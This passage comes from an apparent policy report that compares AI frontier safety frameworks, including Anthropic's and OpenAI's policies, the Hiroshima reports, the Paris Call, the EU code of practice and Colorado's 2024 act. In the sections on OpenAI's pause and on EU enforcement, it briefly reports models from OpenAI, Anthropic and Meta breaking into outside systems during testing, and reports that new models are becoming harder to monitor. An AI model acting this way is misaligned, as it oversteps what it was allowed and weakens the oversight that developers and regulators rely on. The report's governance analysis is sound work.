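xAI is an example of how far documents and conduct can diverge. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. xAI's draft framework also had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the next month, left those thresholds out. xAI may have had good technical reasons for the change, but a threshold that disappears a month after a model passes it can't have restrained anybody.

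The raters aren't entirely independent either. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and Siméon Campos, whose paper supplied the criteria, is one of the raters. They disclose their work for G42 and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to matter.

Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here because its framework has firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

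One of these broader assessments is a newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026, in which seven experts graded nine companies across six areas. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first again and led in five areas, but that the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats. Anthropic's first place in both ratings is some reassurance that they aren't arbitrary, but it only shows how Anthropic compares with the other companies, and SaferAI's 34% score was for a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

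California's SB 53 may be giving companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. A developer that promises to pause at a precise threshold can be fined for continuing past it, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" would be much harder to catch in a violation. The law should make companies take their existing promises more seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to add specific ones. It doesn't settle what counts as a violation, so it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

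### Whether "High" and "Critical" mean the same thing

When the companies signed in Seoul, Yi Zeng of the Center for Long-term AI in China said that thresholds would have to be interoperable. Comparing OpenAI and Microsoft is a good test of this because both use the words "High" and "Critical" for help with biological and chemical weapons, though Microsoft's levels also cover radiological and nuclear ones. The table applies the two frameworks' definitions, as quoted by METR, to five hypothetical models.

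| What the model can do | Level at OpenAI | Level at Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help a science graduate make a known weapon | High | High |
| Make it much easier for someone with little skill to make a known weapon | High | Critical |
| Help an expert make a new weapon that isn't exceptionally dangerous | Below Critical, and High doesn't mention it | High |
| Help an expert make a new and highly dangerous weapon | Critical | Critical |
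| Make a regulated biological agent from start to finish without human help | Critical | No specific level |

The two companies agree on the first and fourth models but differ on the second. Microsoft raises a model's level as the person it helps becomes less skilled, so it would move the second model up. OpenAI raises the level when the weapon is new or the model needs no human, so it would keep the second model at High.

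This would change which safeguards the model needs. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and other safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards against the harm itself during development. If OpenAI and Microsoft each told a government that none of their models had reached Critical, they would be ruling out different dangers.

OpenAI and Microsoft may also use different baselines to measure how much a model adds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's definitions have no baseline year. If Microsoft's testers compared a new model with what people can already do using other chatbots, the model would seem to add less than it would against OpenAI's baseline.

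Both companies also rely on words such as "meaningful", which two teams of experts could easily interpret differently. Governments or developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few reference cases, like the five in the table, and having each company say which level it would assign to each. This would not require every company to adopt the same policy.

### Anthropic's retreat from an unconditional pause

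Developers revise these frameworks often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) covered an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic's most important change came in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and openly dropped that commitment.

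Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, some of the safeguards for future models may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

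An argument about competition underlies these reasons. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now ties its commitments to what competitors do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

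| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

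The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and covers the case where a firm promise would hurt Anthropic most. It is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, because the UK government's description of that promise includes no exception for cases where competitors are careless.

Anthropic's argument has merit, since a pause by one developer doesn't remove the danger from the others, but every developer in a close race can make the same argument about its rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that people had relied on. On this view, nobody should put much weight on its new promises either. That seems too strong, but outsiders now have good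 reason to discount any voluntary promise that would become hard to keep.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and must disclose when it considers the absolute risk significant, even if competitors pose the same risk. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to competitors, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the decision. A later revision let the trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Even if the trust doesn't demand one, Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

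The policy also has a public record of every revision, which makes small retreats visible. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that only a few employees could steal a model, and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was the greater danger. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic began applying it to its models.

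### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a framework can change what a developer does. Its Preparedness Framework has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the goal.

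On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had crossed this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further steps:

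- The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August.
- Monitoring was using computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output.

These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. The framework was only part of the reason for them, because OpenAI was also responding to the incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It had paused some research work immediately after that incident. But it added the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use once it judged that the model might be Critical, so that step is a fairly clear effect of the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the first at this level.

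OpenAI acted on a "cannot rule out" judgment more than three weeks before it was sure. Anthropic did the same in 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to models that might have crossed a biological threshold. This is a sensible way to use an ambiguous threshold, and it weakens the case for abandoning thresholds because they are ambiguous. It doesn't address Anthropic's other concern, that no company can build some safeguards alone.

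OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework. Before August, its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every model that used tools in training or tests. It now requires more evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and plans to revise the framework to match. This is the reverse of Anthropic's change, because OpenAI made its practice stricter before revising its written promise.

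All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, but that account goes further than a published policy because it gives dates, names the model and describes work that stopped.

### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. That October, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework in which developers explain how they apply the code. Its questions cover seven areas:

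1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages those risks and protects its systems
3. what it publishes about its systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
6. what research it does on safety and risks to society
7. how it uses AI for wider human benefit

About 20 organisations published answers in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and some much smaller organisations. The OECD published each organisation's answers without auditing them.

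The Seoul frameworks mostly cover what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. The Hiroshima reports complement them by describing what an organisation does now. Their questions also cover ordinary problems such as bias and privacy, which most Seoul frameworks leave out. Because every organisation answers the same questions, readers can compare two companies' answers directly, without first working out which parts of their policies correspond.

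But asking every participant the same questions doesn't guarantee comparable answers. The OECD analysed the reports and found that few participants disclosed their full methods or checked their controls against outcomes. One company might write that it tests for bias before release, and another that it does so "regularly with diverse data". A reader can't tell from either answer which groups the company compared, how large a difference it found, or whether users later complained less.

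The more serious gap is that the reports leave out outcomes. A developer can describe a filter in detail without knowing how many harmful answers get past it once customers are using the model. Responsible Care had the same weakness, and only separate emissions data exposed it. No such data exist for most of the harms covered in a Hiroshima report.

### Choosing a supplier with these documents

If the vendor of the lending assistant were choosing between models from three developers, it could use the Hiroshima reports to draw up a shortlist. If one developer describes how it tests for unfair treatment and how customers can report incidents, and another answers in two general sentences, the first is probably easier to work with. A developer with no report isn't necessarily worse, because it may have had no reason to take part.

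SaferAI's ratings would be a poor guide for a vendor that wants its assistant to treat loan applicants fairly. Cohere came last, partly because it rejected several catastrophic risks as insufficiently studied, but its framework is one of only two that METR lists as covering discrimination. The highest score marks the most complete written plan for extreme dangers, which is reasonable to care about as a citizen but has little to do with how fairly the assistant treats applicants.

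The Seoul frameworks are more useful to the vendor for planning. A developer that takes its thresholds seriously may delay a model, restrict who can use it, or add filters that change its answers. A vendor that had promised the bank an upgrade based on OpenAI's next model would have wanted to know in August 2026 that some of the training had stopped. It could have learned from the framework that such a pause was possible, and allowed extra time in its contract with the bank.

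Even with both kinds of document, the vendor still has to test each candidate model on its own cases and negotiate for notice of updates. The bank is again in a weaker position, because the model companies write these reports and don't cover the vendor's changes to the model. The bank could at least ask which documents the vendor read and what it did as a result.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that builds on both schemes. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while Government.nl calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include France, the UK, Japan and Canada, and the companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

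The signatories' most useful promise for outsiders is to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard form and to create a public repository for them. If they do, readers could compare test results as well as policies, which neither the Seoul frameworks nor the Hiroshima reports allow. Developers also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to building ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies would share information about serious incidents.

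However, the planned common framework concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so the repository may contain little about fairness in lending. The signatories accept that everyone in the AI ecosystem is responsible according to their role, but the declaration gives specific duties only to governments and frontier developers, not to companies like the vendor or the bank.

The Paris Call also has no deadlines, and developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. The record from Seoul supports that criticism. Mistral AI, one of the nine companies, also signed the Seoul commitments, which did have a deadline, but it is among the six companies on METR's list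 that hadn't published a framework.

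## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act already imposes the duties that the code covers. A company that declines to sign must meet them in some other way, whereas a developer that ignores its Seoul commitments breaks no law. The code therefore gives some idea of what a voluntary framework adds when a law and a regulator back it.

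### Three chapters and two ways to comply

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists three chapters.

| Chapter | Which developers it concerns | What signatories promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | All developers of general-purpose models | Document each model, and share parts of the documentation with authorities and with companies that build on the model |
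| Copyright | All developers of general-purpose models | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and security | The few whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm | Assess and reduce these risks, and protect the model |

According to the law firm Freshfields, the copyright chapter requires signatories to respect the technical protocols that copyright holders use to reserve their rights, and requires developers of open-source models to warn users against infringing uses.

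Signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For signatories, the AI Office will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

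A company that doesn't sign the code must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain how that satisfies the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much legal protection signing the code gives. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says that signing creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would assume a signatory complies unless someone shows otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that only a formally recognised European standard creates this presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The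 second reading seems right because it follows the Act's wording, which lets developers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can still decide that a signatory broke the law.

The code also can't become binding on everyone. The Act originally let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU, but lawmakers removed that power in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version if the text changes.

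### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 in September. Eight names had disappeared and one had been added, and the Commission gave no reason. None of the eight is a major model developer, so the drop matters less than its size would suggest.

The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign any part of the code. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the September list.

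xAI's choice is slightly unfortunate for its customers. The chapter it accepted mostly concerns catastrophic risks, while one of the two it refused contains the promises to companies that build on a model.

### What the documentation form records

The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which a developer can fill in for each model. The form has more than 30 items, each marked for the AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model, or some combination of these.

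| Information | Companies building on the model | AI Office | National authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the developer and model, and release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any earlier model that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General architecture, and kinds of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range | A precise figure | A range |
| Acceptable use policy, and intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
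| Kinds of AI system the model does or doesn't suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to connect the model, and the hardware and software it needs | Yes | No | No |
| Types and sources of training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for dealing with bias in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
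| Main training steps, and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, training time and computing power | No | Precise figures | Rough figures |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |

Developers should give companies that build on the model the part of its documentation meant for them, unprompted. The AI Office receives its part only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model.

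Developers have good reason to keep some of this from customers, because details of how they trained a model could help a rival. They have less reason to withhold the item on bias, for which the form recommends only 200 words.

### What the lending vendor would get

Suppose the vendor of the lending assistant wants to sell it to an Irish bank and is choosing a model. The most useful items for the vendor are the acceptable use policy and the kinds of system the model suits. If a developer says not to use its model in tools that recommend loan refusals, the vendor can rule that model out before spending anything on integration. But developers may describe either the uses they intend or the ones they prohibit, so a developer could list "document analysis" as an intended use and not mention credit.

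The vendor would not learn which countries and languages the training data covers, or what the developer did about bias in the data. The form also has no item for test results, error rates or known weaknesses. Even a fully accurate form might not help the vendor predict whether the assistant will treat applicants equally.

The vendor needs to ask for that information. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, includes a promise to answer further questions within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The vendor could ask how accurately the model reads scanned payslips, whether the developer has tested it with different names, and what changed in the latest version. This is an improvement on the American vendor's position, which depends on its contract.

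The promise covers only information that the vendor needs both to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act, and developers can withhold trade secrets. The Act's rules for high-risk systems such as the lending assistant don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a reluctant developer could argue that the vendor doesn't need bias results to comply. That would be a narrow reading, since the vendor has to prepare for the rules, but the text doesn't rule it out.

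Signatories also promise to update the documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of a model, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. This only partly addresses the problem of unannounced updates, because the form mostly describes what a model is and how the developer made it. An update could make the assistant refuse more applicants with minority names without changing any answer on the form.

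The chapter's measures don't apply to most free, open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, so a vendor that builds on one may have no documentation to ask for. The chapter also does less for the bank, which only uses the finished assistant and so doesn't count as a company that builds on the model. The vendor must respect the confidentiality of the documentation it receives, so it may need the developer's permission to show the bank any of it. The code encourages developers to publish their documentation, which would solve this problem, but doesn't require them to.

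### Complaining about a supplier

If the developer doesn't answer, the vendor can complain to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The European Commission announced the channel in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and promised to keep the information confidential. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that complaints can concern a developer's duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.

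The complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, so it can also be made against developers that never signed the code. The 14-day limit for providing documentation is in the code but not in the Act, so a signatory that takes six weeks to reply has violated the code but may not have broken the law. The AI Office could still take the delay into account, since it monitors whether signatories follow the code.

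The Commission doesn't have to open a case. If it opens one because of a vendor's complaint and later wants to drop it, it must first let the vendor give its views, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the official rules. Many vendors will hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. A small vendor's question may be specific enough for the developer to guess who complained, even if the AI Office never names the vendor.

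Neither a refused applicant nor the bank can use this channel. The AI Office also has a complaint tool for the public, but it covers only AI systems the Office supervises, mainly those from the same company as the underlying model. Complaints about the lending assistant would go to a national authority. The national authorities may not all be ready, since only eight member states had reported their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026.

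### Who answers for risk inside a developer

Commitment 8, in the safety and security chapter, concerns how a developer organises itself. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The last column shows who might do similar work at the bank.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Similar role at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervising how the developer assesses and reduces its risks | A risk committee of the board |
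| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response when something goes wrong | The head of consumer lending |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | The model risk team |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal audit, perhaps with outside auditors |

Suppose testers find that a new model can help with serious cyberattacks, but the head of research wants to release it. The head of research owns the risk. A safety team in the support and monitoring role should challenge the decision, and auditors should later check whether anyone considered its objections. The board needs to hear from both the safety team and the auditors.

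Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The need for computing power is specific to AI, since a safety team can't rerun an evaluation if the product teams are using all the chips. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, including steps to ensure that people take a balanced approach to risk.

In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the commitment. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist for that measure and implementation priorities for all three measures. The report relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries, though its summary doesn't specify which ones. It treats proportionality as a relevant legal principle, so a developer with 50 employees may not need the same structure as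 Google.

The older practices don't guarantee good results, as the Nimrod safety case showed. But the commitment covers governance, where most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 were weak. Developers must also describe the division of responsibilities in the framework they write under the code. A future round of grading could therefore show whether governance scores rise, and whether they rise more at signatories than at Meta.

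### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce developers' duties under the Act on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with sales of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information, even if the developer has done nothing else wrong.

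The rules on evaluations give the Commission unusually deep access. It can ask for a model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Anthropic gives METR similar access voluntarily.

The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it considers any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against some of the evaluators who know these models best, since OpenAI and Anthropic already work with several of them.

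The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Most public information about the requests' contents comes from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

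More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had picked developers that hadn't published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or hadn't answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said some developers didn't get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

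The more serious cases concern the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported the requests on 9 October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

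Bloomberg reported that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so part of the dispute may be about whether a test that reached real systems by accident is still exempt. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would have a large gap, because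 developers run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release.

### Whether signing makes a difference

The evidence so far doesn't show that signatories behave better than other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed all three chapters, and both had models break into outside systems. Meta, which signed none of the chapters, had a similar incident. Three companies are far too few for a comparison, and signatories may report incidents more readily.

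Signatories also differ in the access they give EU institutions to their models. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in the months before enforcement began, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to let EU institutions use its Claude Mythos model. Both companies were under the same code, so the code does not explain the difference.

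The copyright requests are slightly more informative. The code has 22 signatories, counting xAI, so at least nine of the more than 30 companies that received requests hadn't signed. But the Commission chose recipients partly by whether they had published their training data summaries, and it hasn't said how many of them were signatories. If it named the recipients, anyone could compare the shares of signatories and non-signatories that failed to publish the required summaries.

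Separating the code's effect from the law's is harder still. The Commission published the code 23 days before the duties took effect, so a comparison of developers before and after the summer of 2025 would measure both effects together. Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't solve the problem either, because companies whose practices already fitted the code had less reason to refuse it, and non-signatories that carry out a gap analysis may adopt some of its measures anyway.

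Some of the measures also described existing practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched the safety measures in the code's third draft with passages from documents that leading developers had already published. A signatory that follows one of these measures today may be continuing what it did before.

Mistral AI is a good example of how little outsiders can see. It never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it has since signed the EU code, under which developers of models with systemic risk write a framework for the AI Office. The public may never find out whether the code and the law led Mistral to write a framework after its Seoul promise had not.

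The code's own effect should be easiest to see in details that the Act doesn't contain, such as the 14-day limit. A group of vendors could send the same ten questions to every major developer and record how long each takes to reply and how many it answers properly. If signatories usually replied within two weeks and the others took two months, that would be decent evidence of changed practice. It would be stronger if xAI, which accepted only the safety chapter, were as slow as Meta. Developers that already replied quickly may have been more likely to sign, which could explain some of the gap, but the test would be cheap and wouldn't need access to internal records.

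I suspect the law matters more than the code, but the code probably makes the law easier to enforce, because officials and companies can argue about a specific measure instead of a general duty.

### Criticism from both sides

TechInformed reports that Meta called the code too restrictive and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path". xAI called the parts it refused "overreach". The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

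The Commission responds that the code is voluntary, that companies may comply by other adequate means, and that signing reduces their paperwork. This is true, and Meta's refusal to sign shows that even a large company can stay out. But extra requests and a gap analysis are a real burden on companies that don't sign, and the AI Office decides whether their alternative is adequate. Most of the pressure comes from the Act itself, so companies that object to its duties would still object if there were no code.

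Other critics think the code is too narrow. Its annex recognises risks to fundamental rights, but the four risks it lists are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* finds almost nothing about fundamental rights in that list. Discrimination in lending is therefore unlikely to get much attention under the safety chapter. In its July 2026 announcement, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers must address, but it didn't add them to the code's list.

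In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of penalties. Virkkunen had told an audience in Dublin in October that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules", but requests for information still rely on the companies' own answers. Evaluating a model directly would address the criticism better.

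Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. If so, it isn't clear whether the companies reported the incidents early because of the code, the Act or the likelihood that the news would come out anyway.

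The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much checking. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Virkkunen pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and to the powers that would begin in August. Those powers let the Commission demand access to a model, but the Commission still needs staff who can find problems in it.

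## Colorado and Texas: rewarding the use of a framework by law

Legislators in Colorado and Texas offered companies some legal protection for following existing frameworks, mainly NIST's, whereas independent experts wrote the EU code for one particular law. Neither state required companies to follow the NIST AI RMF, but doing so would make it easier for them to defend themselves.

Legislators can reward the use of a framework in several ways. They can make it the standard for a general duty, so that a court compares a company's precautions with what NIST recommends. They can create a rebuttable presumption, so that a court assumes a company took reasonable care until the state proves it didn't. Or they can create an affirmative defence, under which a company that broke a rule avoids liability if it proves certain facts, for instance that it followed a framework and fixed the problem. Ohio's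 safe harbour for cybersecurity is an affirmative defence. Colorado's legislators used all three in 2024.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The lending assistant would have been covered because loan officers use its recommendations as a basis for their decisions.

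Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. To get the presumption of reasonable care, each had to carry out its own list of duties. The vendor, as a developer, would have owed the bank documents on:

- foreseeable uses of the assistant, and uses known to be harmful
- the type of data it trained on, and how the vendor checked that data for bias
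- known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the vendor evaluated the assistant's performance and dealt with discrimination before selling it
- how people should use and monitor it
- whatever else the bank needed to assess its impact, as far as feasible

This list comes closer to answering the bank's questions than most of the voluntary schemes do. The EU's form for general-purpose models, for example, has no item for test results. The vendor could still have withheld trade secrets, and a description of how it tested the assistant need not include the results.

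The vendor also had to warn the attorney general and all its known customers within 90 days of a credible report from another bank that the assistant had discriminated.

The act was much less clear about the model company's duties. Other developers had a right to the same documents as deployers, but only for high-risk systems. Since a general-purpose model is not built specifically to decide loans, the model company could have argued that these duties started with the vendor.

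The bank's duties were heavier. It would have needed a risk management programme and yearly checks of the assistant's impact and of whether it discriminated. It would also have had to tell applicants about the assistant, give refused applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

A bank automatically counted as complying with the act if its examiners applied published guidance on high-risk AI that was about as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026 almost certainly did not meet this standard, since it excludes generative AI and sets no binding requirements.

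### What the NIST framework did in the act

The NIST AI RMF appeared in two places. The bank's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of several factors, including the bank's size, the sensitivity of its data, and the guidance in the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework about as strict as the act. A reasonable programme helped the bank earn the presumption of reasonable care, but only if the bank also met its other duties. The vendor's presumption didn't depend on a framework.

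The affirmative defence was more demanding. A company had to prove that it had discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and had then cured it. It also had to prove that it was complying with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework about as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

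If the word "and" is read literally, a vendor that followed only the NIST AI RMF might have lost the defence, while one that followed a single, less well-known framework could have kept it. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), refers to compliance with *a* recognised framework, so the "and" may have been a drafting mistake.

"In compliance" is also an awkward test for the NIST AI RMF, which lets organisations choose which of its 72 subcategories to apply. The looser test for the bank's programme suits it better, because a judge can consider whether the bank had a good reason for leaving one out.

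### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. The main duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed, but in a special session that August, legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

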